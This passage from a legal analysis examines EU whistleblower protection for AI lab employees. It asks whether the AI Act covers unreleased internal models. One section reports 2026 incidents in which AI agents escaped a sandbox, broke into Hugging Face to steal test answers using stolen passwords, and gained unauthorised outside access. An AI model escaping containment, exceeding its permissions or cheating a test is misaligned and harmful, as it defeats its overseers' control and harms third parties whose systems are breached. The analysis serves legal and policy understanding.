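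The AI Office might already know something about the model. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report for a released model to outline how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must also outline how more advanced models may differ in capabilities. But both descriptions can be "high-level", so a company could truthfully write that it expects its next models to be considerably better at AI research without mentioning that one of them has already doubled the pace of the company's work.

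*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026, and that it covered the automation of AI research. A precise figure from an insider would help officials follow that trend, even if it exposed no wrongdoing.

Small changes to the facts could produce a breach, or at least a departure from the Code. Suppose the company's framework forecasts that its models will first exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far in 2028, but the secret model has already exceeded it. Measure 1.3 calls for the company to reassess the framework when changes in a model's capabilities may have made the framework inadequate. If management leaves the old forecast in place, the filing is no longer accurate, though it was truthful in the spring. An insider would have a stronger case with evidence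 that management already expected an earlier date when it filed the forecast.

Measure 4.2 is relevant to the fears of the employees who spoke to Mills. A signatory may go ahead with developing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues define use to include the company's own use. If a company's internal tests show that it can't contain a model, and that risk is unacceptable under its own criteria, it can't simply keep using the model for research. Again, this applies to an unreleased model only if the Act does.

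An accident could also create a duty to report. The European Commission counts it as a serious incident if a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems, and Measure 9.3 gives the company five days to report this after learning of its model's involvement. If staff stop the model in time, the event is a near miss, which doesn't require its own incident report but may oblige the company to update a Model Report. The boundary is not always clear. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) noted in February that the criteria for a serious incident were still partly unspecified.

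An employee in Case D should therefore check the company's forecasts, risk decisions and incident records before reporting the speed-up alone. Protection requires only reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach, but an employee who knows that every filing is truthful and that the company has met all its duties would find it hard to claim such grounds.

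## Whether the Act covers models that have not been released

A developer's staff use a new model before anyone else does. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo (2025) in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect companies' internal models to be better than their public ones most of the time, and often to run with fewer safeguards. They think the gap may grow as AI speeds up the companies' research.

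If the AI Act's duties begin only at release, they do not apply in the months before it, when an insider's information is most useful. They would also never apply to a model that the company does not release.

The Act does not mention internal deployment. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Whether the EU Act covers unreleased models depends on a few definitions and exemptions that lawmakers wrote mainly for products.

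### What the texts provide

Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, and to companies that place GPAI models on the EU market. An AI system is one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window or a set of coding tools. A system that is put into service can therefore come under the Act even if it is never placed on the market, but a model comes under it only if it is placed on the market.

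"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. This includes supplying it free of charge, as long as the supply is for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A company that gives engineers in its EU office a coding agent built on its own model fits this definition well. But the definition covers only systems, and the duties to test and secure the most capable AI apply to models.

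Two exemptions then narrow the scope:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has built and deployed specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions does not qualify.

The Act's definition of a GPAI model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

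Recital 97 supports arguments both for and against covering unreleased models. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.) Under the recital, a company places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. But the recital also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

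The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, as Pistillo notes. The guidelines only explain the Act, so the recital's conditions presumably apply to this example.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and includes every later version that comes from it. If a company sells a model and secretly trains it into a far better one, the better version is therefore part of a model already on the market, and Article 2(8) no longer exempts work on it. It is harder to determine whether the Act covers a model from a new training run when the company has released no version of it.

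Signatories of the Code of Practice also commit to assessing risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before release. Pistillo cautions that this commitment concerns how early a company must start assessing a model that the Act covers, and does not settle whether the Act covers a model that will never be released outside the company.

### The case for covering internal use

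Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that internal use generally triggers the Act. Suppose a company finishes a new model, connects it to its code and computers, and has its engineers, some of them in an EU office, use it to build the next product. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The model and its tools together form an AI system. The Act's definition of a system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company.
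2. By giving the system to staff in the EU, the company has supplied it for its own use there, and so has put it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, the company has therefore placed the model on the market too.
4. The model duties apply unless an exemption does.

This reasoning would apply to all but a few useful models, because a model can do little research until someone gives it tools, computing power and access to code. Pistillo adds that the alternative reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal tools but not the general-purpose models most likely to cause large-scale harm.

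Pistillo also suggests a more direct argument, that internal use itself counts as placing a model on the market. A "commercial activity" need not involve a sale, and the Commission's general guide to EU product rules requires only a business-related context. But he concedes that this may stretch the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and most people would find it odd to say that a company has placed a model on the market when only its own engineers use it.

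The company might call its work scientific research. The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, but Recital 25 contrasts the two. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and work to develop a product or scale up its manufacture as product-oriented. Under this distinction, scientific research on AI would include training small models to misbehave to study the failure, or examining models' internals to see how they compute. Product-oriented research would include improving the training process for the next commercial model.

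The analogy is useful but not conclusive. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and nobody doubts that it is used for science, so scale is a poor test of whether work counts as scientific research. Scientific research is also a broad category in EU data protection law, including technological development and privately funded work, and a company would surely cite that law.

The exemption's wording is a bigger obstacle for the company. A general-purpose model that also writes product code, or that the company hopes to sell later, does not have science as its "sole purpose", even if some of its users are scientists. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that even researchers who publish code and models alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. A model that speeds up commercial development at Anthropic or OpenAI seems much less likely to be exempt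 than those researchers' models.

Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) arguably exempts testing before internal use. It is unclear whether the exemption covers everything before internal use, including the main training run, or only some of it. It is also unclear when testing ends. Engineers who try out a new model on their real work are both testing it and using it, and a company could describe many months of this as a test.

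### The case against

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, takes the opposing view. Commenting on the incidents of summer 2026, he told Euronews that the "AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity."

The strongest textual support for excluding internal models is in Article 2(1), where lawmakers wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence. Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to overcome the omission, but elsewhere in the same memorandum he rejects a generous reading of another recital because a recital can't depart from the articles. A company's lawyers could make the same objection to him. He would answer that he uses Recital 97 to explain what "placing on the market" means, which the EU's Court of Justice allows, but it is not obvious that a court would accept that distinction.

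Recital 97's sentence about purely internal processes is another problem. Pistillo quotes it in a footnote but doesn't use it in his argument. Its scope depends largely on how "essential" is read. A model that summarises meetings is clearly not essential for providing a product. A model that writes most of the next product's code might be, because the company could not finish the product on time without it. But a company could reply that customers will use the finished product, which runs without the model that helped to build it. On that narrower reading, most AI research would count as purely internal.

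The same sentence is also evidence against the view that only release counts, because lawmakers would have had no reason to exempt some internal use if internal use could never trigger the duties. The text therefore best fits a middle position, in which some internal use counts and some doesn't. It is disputed whether using a secret model to speed up AI research counts, and this is the use that matters most for hidden capability jumps. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cautiously concludes that companies cannot assume a model stays out of scope because it stays in-house.

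Location may matter even more. "Own use" has to be use in the EU, and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret this requirement. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, for example when American staff send a model's research results to European colleagues. But that rule applies to systems. For the Act to cover the model through Recital 97, the company must still have put the system into service, and the definition of that term requires use in the EU. On this reading, a company could keep its most capable model outside the Act by not letting its European employees use it.

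### The escapes of summer 2026

This question arose in practice in July 2026, in an incident that Arnold and Llerena describe. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a serious breach of its systems and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had turned off the safety filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. They also used stolen passwords, according to the law firm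 Faegre Drinker (2026).

The episode was larger than it first appeared. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. By 1 October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

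By Faisal's account, Anthropic then checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar failures and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. They were supposed to be isolated, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them with internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and notified the partner and the three organisations on 27 July. It made the incidents public on 31 July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

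Both companies disclosed what had happened, and OpenAI also told the AI Office. It might not have had to tell American authorities. The incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack clearly met every part of that test.

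Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the EU rules, but that future ones may not be. Article 2(8) exempts tests only until a model is on the market, so it offers little protection for a test of a model that EU customers already use. But if an escape involved only models that the company had never released, the duty to report it would depend on the disputed question of whether the Act covers internal deployment.

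### How the Commission and its critics read the exemption

In September, the European Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, such as the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. The Commission said it would assess incidents case by case.

In October a Commission official took a different position, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. In the official's view, the Hugging Face attack met the condition for enforcement, and Euronews reported that it had affected customers in the EU.

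The two statements have different consequences for whistleblowers. If internal use can count as market placement, an employee could report an untested model that colleagues rely on every day, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the Act applies to a model under test only after it escapes, the employee has no breach to report until then.

The virus comparison makes good sense as policy, but the Act's text supports it less. Scannell told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development. He has a point, since both ways a model can come under the Act involve a company supplying something to someone, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. The exclusion of real-world testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because even if an accidental escape counts as a real-world test, that only removes an exemption, and the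 Act must still apply to the model.

The Commission has a better argument based on the company's conduct before the escape. The risk duties in Article 55 extend to a model's development, which is hard to reconcile with Scannell's claim that the Act has nothing to do with development. The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the Commission's plans seem to have a similar argument in mind. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, they think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The argument is strongest for models that the companies had already released. For unreleased models, the Commission would still have to show that Article 55 applied.

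Lawmakers and campaigners have mostly asked for clarity. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission should explain its reading as soon as possible, and that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need an update if the exemption were broad enough to cover escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

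Whether the Act covers unreleased models remains unsettled, despite the 2026 changes to the Act and the Commission's later statements. The first major amendment came into force around the beginning of August, according to Faegre Drinker, but lawyers and lawmakers were still arguing about the exemption in September. In December, Faisal described the Act's application to the incidents as contested.

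The Commission may soon have to commit to a legal position. It sent both companies requests for information and was still assessing their replies in early December. Stanciuc reports that it could open formal investigations that month or in January. A formal case would give it a reason to set out its legal reasoning in full, which a company could then challenge in court. But the case would be about escapes, so the Commission could win it without establishing anything about a secret model that stays contained.

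### What this means for the person reporting

Koivula and Koch wrote their whistleblower guide before the summer's incidents, but their doubt about whether the Directive protects reports of purely internal risks still applies. How much that doubt matters depends on what the model is doing. The table compares the two readings for a provider with duties under Article 55.

| Situation | If internal use can count | If only release counts |
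|---|---|---|
| An improved version of a model already on the EU market | Covered | Covered, if a court accepts the Commission's view that both versions are one model |
| A new model that EU staff use to build products | Probably covered | Not covered |
| A new model that only staff outside the EU use | Doubtful | Not covered |
| A model built and used only for scientific experiments | Not covered | Not covered |
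| A new model still in its first tests, with no escape | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A new model that escapes a test and causes harm in the EU | Covered, according to the Commission official | Not covered |

Employees still have some protection despite this uncertainty, because the Directive requires only reasonable cause to believe that there was a breach. An employee who thinks the Act covers an internal model could cite the Commission's September statement, Recital 97 and published legal analysis. An employer would have some difficulty persuading a court that this belief was unreasonable, even if the court decided that the Act did not apply. The employee's position is weaker if the model was still in its first tests, because a Commission official has said that the Commission won't enforce the Act at that stage.

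The employee needs a reasonable belief about the Act's scope, and the report must also point to a duty that the company seems to have broken.

A company might also arrange its work to stay outside the Act's scope, for example by barring EU staff from a model solely to avoid the duty to test it. An employee could report this as conduct that defeats the law's purpose, but this would be hard to argue. The company could answer that the Act's territorial limits are part of the law, and that limiting access to a powerful model is a sensible precaution.

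Besides tracing the model's training run, an insider would therefore do well to find out whether colleagues in the EU use the model or receive its output, and whether they use it for product work. These facts could determine whether the AI Office has any power over the model, though they may seem less interesting than a surprising test score.

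## Protection from retaliation under the Whistleblower Directive

The Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn of a possible breach through their work, have reasonable grounds for reporting it, and use a permitted route. They can report internally, report to an authority or, under stricter conditions, go public. They don't have to report internally first.

### Who has protection

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects staff, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and unpaid trainees who report. A company also may not retaliate at work against the reporter's colleagues or relatives, or against a facilitator, someone who helps with the report in confidence.

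The Directive also prohibits retaliation against an organisation that the reporter works for. For example, if an AI company hires a firm to test an unreleased model and one of the firm's testers reports a breach, the company may not cancel the firm's contract in response. This could matter a lot to outside evaluators, who depend on companies for access. But only individuals count as reporters, so a firm that reported under its own name would have no protection. Facilitators must also be individuals, and Koivula and Koch point out that this excludes support organisations.

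Under the Directive's recitals, a whistleblower's motives are irrelevant to whether they are protected. An engineer who reports a missed safety test mainly to let officials know how fast AI is advancing has the same protection as one who cares only about the test.

### Reasonable grounds to believe

Article 6 requires the whistleblower to have reasonable grounds, at the time of the report, to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. Proof isn't required, and Article 5 counts reasonable suspicions as information on a breach. It also covers attempts to conceal a breach and breaches that are very likely to happen. An engineer who learns that the company has decided not to notify the Commission of a new model therefore doesn't have to wait for the two-week deadline to pass before reporting it.

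Recital 43 excludes from protection people who report unsubstantiated rumours, hearsay or information that is already fully public. An employee who has only heard a colleague call another team's model "terrifying" would probably be excluded. A tester whose manager told her to leave an alarming result out of the Model Report probably would not be, even if she never saw the final version and someone later put the result back in.

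Protection is less certain for a researcher who has seen startling scores, knows that the company has announced nothing, and wrongly believes that the AI Act requires companies to tell the AI Office about any large gain. The Directive can still protect him, because recital 43 extends to conduct that the reporter has "reasonable grounds to consider as breaches". A court would judge his belief by the information available to him, so the mistake would be easier to excuse in a researcher who has never seen the company's filings than in the compliance lawyer who wrote them.

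Still, he needs some reason to think that the company broke a rule, and its silence towards the public is weak evidence of that. It could help him greatly to know one more fact, for instance that nobody has repeated the safety tests since the scores jumped. He can also get advice before he reports. Article 20 obliges member states to provide free, independent advice on procedures and protection. Under recital 89, this should include individual, confidential advice on whether the rules cover the information in question. Koivula and Koch note that in Germany, the Federal Office of Justice advises people on protection before they submit anything.

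### Obeying the letter of the law

Article 5 defines breaches as acts or omissions that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of the rules. Recital 42 connects the second kind to the EU Court of Justice's case law on abusive practices, which generally looks for an artificial arrangement that formally satisfies a rule and an intention to gain an advantage from it.

Imagine a company that always runs its hardest capability tests the week after it files a Model Report. Each report contains every relevant result the company has, and none of the results is alarming. If internal messages show that managers chose the timing for that reason, an employee could reasonably report the practice as one that defeats the purpose of the reporting rules. (The company may well have breached its testing duties too.)

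Secrecy alone does not count as this second kind of breach. A company that tells the AI Office everything and the public almost nothing is using the AI Act's rules much as lawmakers wrote them. An employee would have a better argument if the company had arranged its work to keep the AI Office from learning what a model can do.

### The AI Office or a national authority

Since August 2026, it has been fairly clear in law that someone who reports an AI Act breach directly to the AI Office can qualify for the same protection from retaliation as someone who reports to a national authority. Blueprint for Free Speech wrote that until the whistleblower tool opened, it was unclear whether insiders could safely take concerns about the most powerful models to the AI Office. The Directive defines external reporting as reporting to a competent national authority, which alone would exclude the AI Office,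 but Article 6(4) protects people who report breaches to the relevant EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies under the same conditions as people who report externally. Recital 69 names the Commission, which includes the AI Office, among the EU bodies that have channels for such reports.

Koivula and Koch expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can refer the case to EU bodies. They wrote this before the AI Office's reporting tool existed, when they could say only that direct reporting to EU bodies was "likely possible", so part of their advice is out of date. National authorities still have some advantages. National law binds them to deadlines, follow-up and confidentiality, whereas the AI Office has made similar commitments voluntarily. National authorities must also help a reporter who faces retaliation and, under recital 90, should supply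 proof that the report was made.

A less obvious advantage concerns public disclosure. One route to protection for going public requires an earlier external report "in accordance with Chapters II and III", and Chapter III covers national authorities. Someone who reported only to the AI Office and received no response could argue that Article 6(4) puts them in the same position as someone who reported to a national authority. That seems the more sensible reading, because otherwise people who used the EU's own channel would lose this route to protection, but an employer could dispute it based on the wording.

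| | AI Office | National authority |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Yes, through Article 6(4) | Yes, through Article 10 |
| Anonymous reports | Accepted | Depends on the country |
| Deadlines and confidentiality | The office's own promises | Duties under national law |
| Supervises GPAI providers | Yes | No, so it has to pass the report on |
| Counts as the first step towards going public | Arguably | Yes |

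The AI Office is usually the better first place to report a hidden capability. It has the experts and the company's filings, and going through a national authority would delay the report and let more people know about it. An insider who expects to need legal protection soon, perhaps because a manager already suspects them, has more reason to report to a national authority or to both. In either case, a dismissed employee would claim protection under national law, because the AI Office can't order a company to reinstate them.

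### Banned reprisals and the burden of proof

Article 19 of the Directive requires member states to prohibit retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists fifteen forms of it. Besides dismissal and demotion, the list includes bad references, non-renewal of a temporary contract, damage to someone's reputation on social media, psychiatric referrals, and industry-wide blacklisting, even by informal agreement. Few companies build frontier models, so an engineer whom all of them refuse to hire may have to leave the field.

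The list also covers financial loss. This presumably includes company shares that an employee would have received by staying, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing AI company. Article 21 requires full compensation in accordance with national law, and recital 94 mentions future loss of income as well as lost wages. Employees can also ask a court for temporary measures, such as stopping a dismissal while the case continues.

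An employee who sues must establish that they made a report and suffered some detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. The reason, given in Recital 93, is that an employer will usually have another explanation ready and more power and resources to document it.

The rule is harder to use for people who reported anonymously. They keep their protection if the company later identifies them, but to use it they must show that they made the report, which gives up whatever anonymity they have left. Keeping access to the reporting tool's inbox could help them show this. The company could also reply that it did not know who the reporter was, and so could not have punished anyone for reporting. A court may not believe this if the company dismissed the employee two days after narrowing its suspects down to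 three people, but the defence is much stronger if the employee was one of two hundred people dismissed in a reorganisation six months later.

The Directive doesn't protect people who knowingly report false information, and member states must have penalties for them. Member states must also have penalties for companies that obstruct a report, or that retaliate or bring vexatious lawsuits against a whistleblower.

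### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

AI companies treat unreleased test results as confidential, and employees typically sign agreements not to share them. Under Article 21, a person who reports in accordance with the Directive doesn't breach such an agreement and incurs no liability for the report, even if it discloses trade secrets. Article 24 prevents a company from removing or limiting these rights through an employment contract, a company policy or an agreement to settle future disputes by arbitration.

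The immunity applies only if the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe that revealing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. This condition matters more for information about capabilities than for most other subjects. Under Recital 91, the immunity does not cover superfluous information, so the law could protect only some parts of a valid report.

If a company trained a model above the compute threshold and never notified the Commission, an engineer revealing that breach needs to report roughly how much computing the company used and when. The model's score on a mathematics test is irrelevant to the allegation, even if it is what the engineer most wants officials to see. If the company instead left a biological weapons result out of its Model Report, that result is the evidence, and the engineer can hardly describe the breach without it. Even then, the engineer doesn't need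 to include the model's instructions for making the weapon.

According to Koivula and Koch, a disclosure of trade secrets must also serve the public interest. Article 21 contains no separate public-interest test. It requires the person to meet the Directive's conditions, including necessity.

The rules on gathering evidence are fairly generous. Recital 92 gives immunity to people who copy documents they can lawfully access, or take them out of the office, even if this breaches their contracts. The immunity also covers reading a colleague's emails or opening files that the reporter doesn't normally use, as long as this raises only civil, administrative or employment issues. It doesn't apply if obtaining the information is a crime in itself. Someone who photographs a results page on their own screen is therefore in a much safer legal position than someone who breaks into a restricted server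 to find it. Downloading the whole model would be riskier still, since it is hard to see why anyone would need it to show that a company had skipped a test.

### When an insider may go public

Public disclosure includes posting on social media and calling a journalist, and Recital 45 also mentions giving information to elected officials, civil society organisations and trade unions. An employee who takes secret test scores to a member of the European Parliament or an AI safety charity therefore probably has to meet the conditions for public disclosure, even if they meant the conversation to be discreet.

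Article 15 offers two main routes to protection for public disclosure. The first is open to a person who has already reported externally, with or without an internal report, if nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Koivula and Koch write that either an internal or an external report is enough, but the text of Article 15 requires an external one. For a report sent on 24 November 2026, the day Mills's article appeared, the three-month limit would end on 24 February 2027 and the six-month limit in late May.

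Disappointment with the outcome of a report doesn't justify public disclosure. Recital 79 calls for objective criteria in judging whether the follow-up was appropriate, and closing a case because the breach was clearly minor can be appropriate. If the AI Office looked into a late Model Report, obtained the missing document and closed the file, the employee couldn't publish the document's contents merely because the public would find them important.

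The second route has no waiting period. A person may go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for instance in an emergency or when the damage could be irreversible. They may also do so if an external report would carry a risk of retaliation, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances, such as a risk that someone will destroy the evidence.

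Could a dangerous capability count as an imminent danger? Not by itself, because Article 15 refers to danger from the *breach*. However frightening a model is, its existence doesn't open this route if the company has obeyed the law. Where there is a breach, the answer depends on how directly it leads to harm:

- If a company releases a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and has done nothing about the danger, an employee has a strong case. Anyone can use the model, and the harm would be irreversible.
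- If a model has repeatedly escaped its test environment and the company keeps running it without the required risk assessment, the case is still good. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it much easier to argue that such fears are reasonable.
- If an untested model on secure servers is doubling the speed of the company's research, the case is weak. The harm would come later, through models that the company has yet to build.

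People who expect transformative AI by 2028 would dispute the last of these. They think an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research is the kind of event that causes irreversible damage, and that by the time the danger is obvious it will be too late to publish anything. The text partly supports them, since it requires only that the breach *may* constitute a danger, and the Commission counts loss of control over AI among the systemic risks. But a judge would have to accept a contested forecast as reasonable grounds, and the company could cite METR's agreement that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. An employee with evidence about a particular model, such as a log of failed containment tests, would be much safer than one who relied on a forecast.

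General doubts about a small office are unlikely to satisfy the condition about ineffective authorities, because Article 15 refers to the particular circumstances of the case. An insider could cite a Commission official's remark that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing as evidence that a report would achieve nothing, but the company would use the same remark to argue that there was no breach to report.

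The necessity test limits what the person may reveal, whichever route applies. Koivula and Koch report that countries have implemented public disclosure differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort. Some countries have separate laws protecting people who speak to the press, and Article 15 does not affect those laws.

### Secrets of state and rewards

The Directive leaves national security to the member states and doesn't override laws on classified information. Its express exclusion covers only certain reports about defence and security procurement, so the rule on classified information could matter more for frontier AI. If a government classified a lab's most capable model, an employee could no longer rely on the Directive to excuse disclosing classified information about it, whatever breach the disclosure revealed.

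Whistleblowers receive compensation for their losses but no reward for reporting. AIWI confirms that the AI Office doesn't pay for information, and the Directive excludes registered informants who report to enforcement authorities in return for payment. An employee with valuable shares therefore risks losing a lot of money by reporting and can at best recover it.

### Cover before August 2026

AIWI disputed the Commission's view that reports of AI Act breaches were not protected before August 2026. It argued in November 2025 that the AI Act is a product-safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, made a similar but more tentative argument in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

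The Directive covers only the product-safety laws in its annex, which the Council of the European Union (2019) described as an "exhaustive list" when negotiators settled the text. The annex refers to general product safety rules, vehicle rules, and the product laws listed in an EU regulation on market surveillance. The AI Act's full title names the nine laws it amended, which include neither the market surveillance regulation nor the Whistleblower Directive.

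A better argument may have been that the Directive also covers breaches "relating to the internal market", and that one of the AI Act's aims is to create a single market for AI products and services. But if that phrase covered every law with such an aim, much of the Directive's annex would be unnecessary.

AIWI's argument could still help someone who reported in early 2026 and whose employer finds out next year, because a reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive applied. The employer would reply that the Commission had publicly warned whistleblowers that they weren't yet covered. Anyone in this position whose concern is still current could send a new report now and have a stronger claim to protection.

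The AI Act's 2026 amendment did not remove the need for protection from retaliation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment's main delay applies to duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Those duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028. The duties of GPAI providers are in a different chapter of the Act.

### Article 87 in national law

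Article 87 of the AI Act is directly applicable, but the Directive it refers to works through national laws. Recital 107 of the Directive recommends that future EU laws specify that the Directive applies and that lawmakers update its annex where necessary. The AI Act specifies that the Directive applies but doesn't update the annex. A country whose whistleblower law copied the annex may therefore have a list that doesn't mention AI.

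Germany has fixed this. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the official gazette on 28 July 2026, added breaches of the AI Act to the German whistleblower law. The change took effect the next day, four days before Article 87 began to apply. Most of the new law concerns AI systems, but the whistleblower amendment covers every provision of the AI Act, including the duties of GPAI providers. The Bundesregierung acknowledged in its March 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), that member states should have completed their implementing laws by August 2025.

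Germany's old list of reportable breaches shows why the amendment was useful. The *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* covered crimes, breaches punishable by a fine if the rule broken protected life, health or workers' rights, and breaches in other listed areas. Releasing a dangerous model untested might have fallen into the second group, but sending a compute notice four weeks late would have been much harder to fit in.

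German law still protects whistleblowers only when they report a breach. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Novellierung des Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes* (2025), a lobbying entry by a German support organisation, calls for extending protection to reports of other serious misconduct and for reviewing the exclusion of national security. The first change could help an employee who sees a company run a dangerous model without breaking any rule, but not one who reports only that the model is very capable.

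Other countries may not need an amendment like Germany's. The Directive sets a minimum, and a national law that protects reports of any unlawful act already covers reports of AI Act violations. Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might lag behind. They added that the Commission had found weaknesses in several national laws, including in their protection against retaliation, even before AI was added to their scope. They also noted that Ireland had not designated a specialist authority to receive reports about AI, although people there could report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

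In a country with a closed list that omits the AI Act, an employee of a private company has several arguments, none of them certain:

1. The national court must interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as possible. This helps if the wording is vague, but a court can't rewrite a list that is plainly closed.
2. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which can create rights against a private company without any national law. Springlex's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024) prints it with recital 172, under which whistleblowers on the AI Act should have protection under EU law. The company would answer that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that directives generally can't impose duties on private companies directly.
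3. The breach may also fall under a law that the national list does include, such as one on data protection or network security.
4. The employee had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was within scope, because Article 87 appears to put it there. This is probably the best argument where national law has copied the test in Article 6 properly.

If all of these fail, the employee may be able to claim damages from the state for not implementing the Directive, but this is a slow way to recover lost pay. Employees outside Germany should therefore ask a local lawyer or advice centre, before reporting, whether national law covers breaches of the AI Act.

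## Legal protection for lab staff in California and London

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its in London, so most of the people who would be first to see a capability jump work outside the EU. They can still use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but European law usually doesn't stop an American employer from dismissing an engineer in California for reporting to the office. The engineer would have to rely on American rules, which lawmakers wrote with American authorities in mind.

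### Where the Directive's protection ends

The Whistleblower Directive's articles on who is protected contain no rule about where a person must work. Koivula and Koch interpret protection as depending on whether EU law, in practice the employment law of a member state, governs the professional relationship, regardless of the person's citizenship.

| Place of work | Employment contract | Protection under the Directive |
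|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Irish company, Irish law | Yes |
| Dublin | American company, California law | Yes, according to Koivula and Koch |
| San Francisco | Irish company, Irish law | Yes, according to Koivula and Koch |
| San Francisco | American company, California law | No |
| London | British company, English law | No |

AIWI uses a slightly different test, which protects only people whose contracts come under EU law. Read strictly, it would exclude the Dublin engineer with a Californian contract. Koivula and Koch's answer is more convincing, because under EU rules on cross-border contracts, an employee who habitually works in a member state keeps that state's mandatory protections whatever law the contract names. A Dublin engineer who spends three months in San Francisco should also keep them, since a temporary posting doesn't change the habitual place of work.

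The San Francisco engineer with an Irish contract is in a weaker position than the table suggests. An Irish court can order the Irish company to pay compensation, but it may have much less influence over the American parent, which controls access to the building and typically grants the shares.

A company's EU office does not protect its staff elsewhere, and the company's legal structure may weaken the rules even inside that office. According to the law firm Freshfields, EU branches of non-EU groups appear to fall outside the Directive, because it refers to legal entities and a branch is not one. But that wording appears in the duty to set up internal reporting channels. Branch employees should still be protected from retaliation, because the Directive gives that protection to individuals. The Directive does not cover offices in Zurich, where several AI companies employ researchers, because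 Switzerland is not in the EU.

A company that bars its EU staff from a secret model therefore strengthens its argument that the AI Act doesn't apply to the model, and also ensures that hardly anyone who sees the model has the Directive's protection.

### California's general whistleblower law

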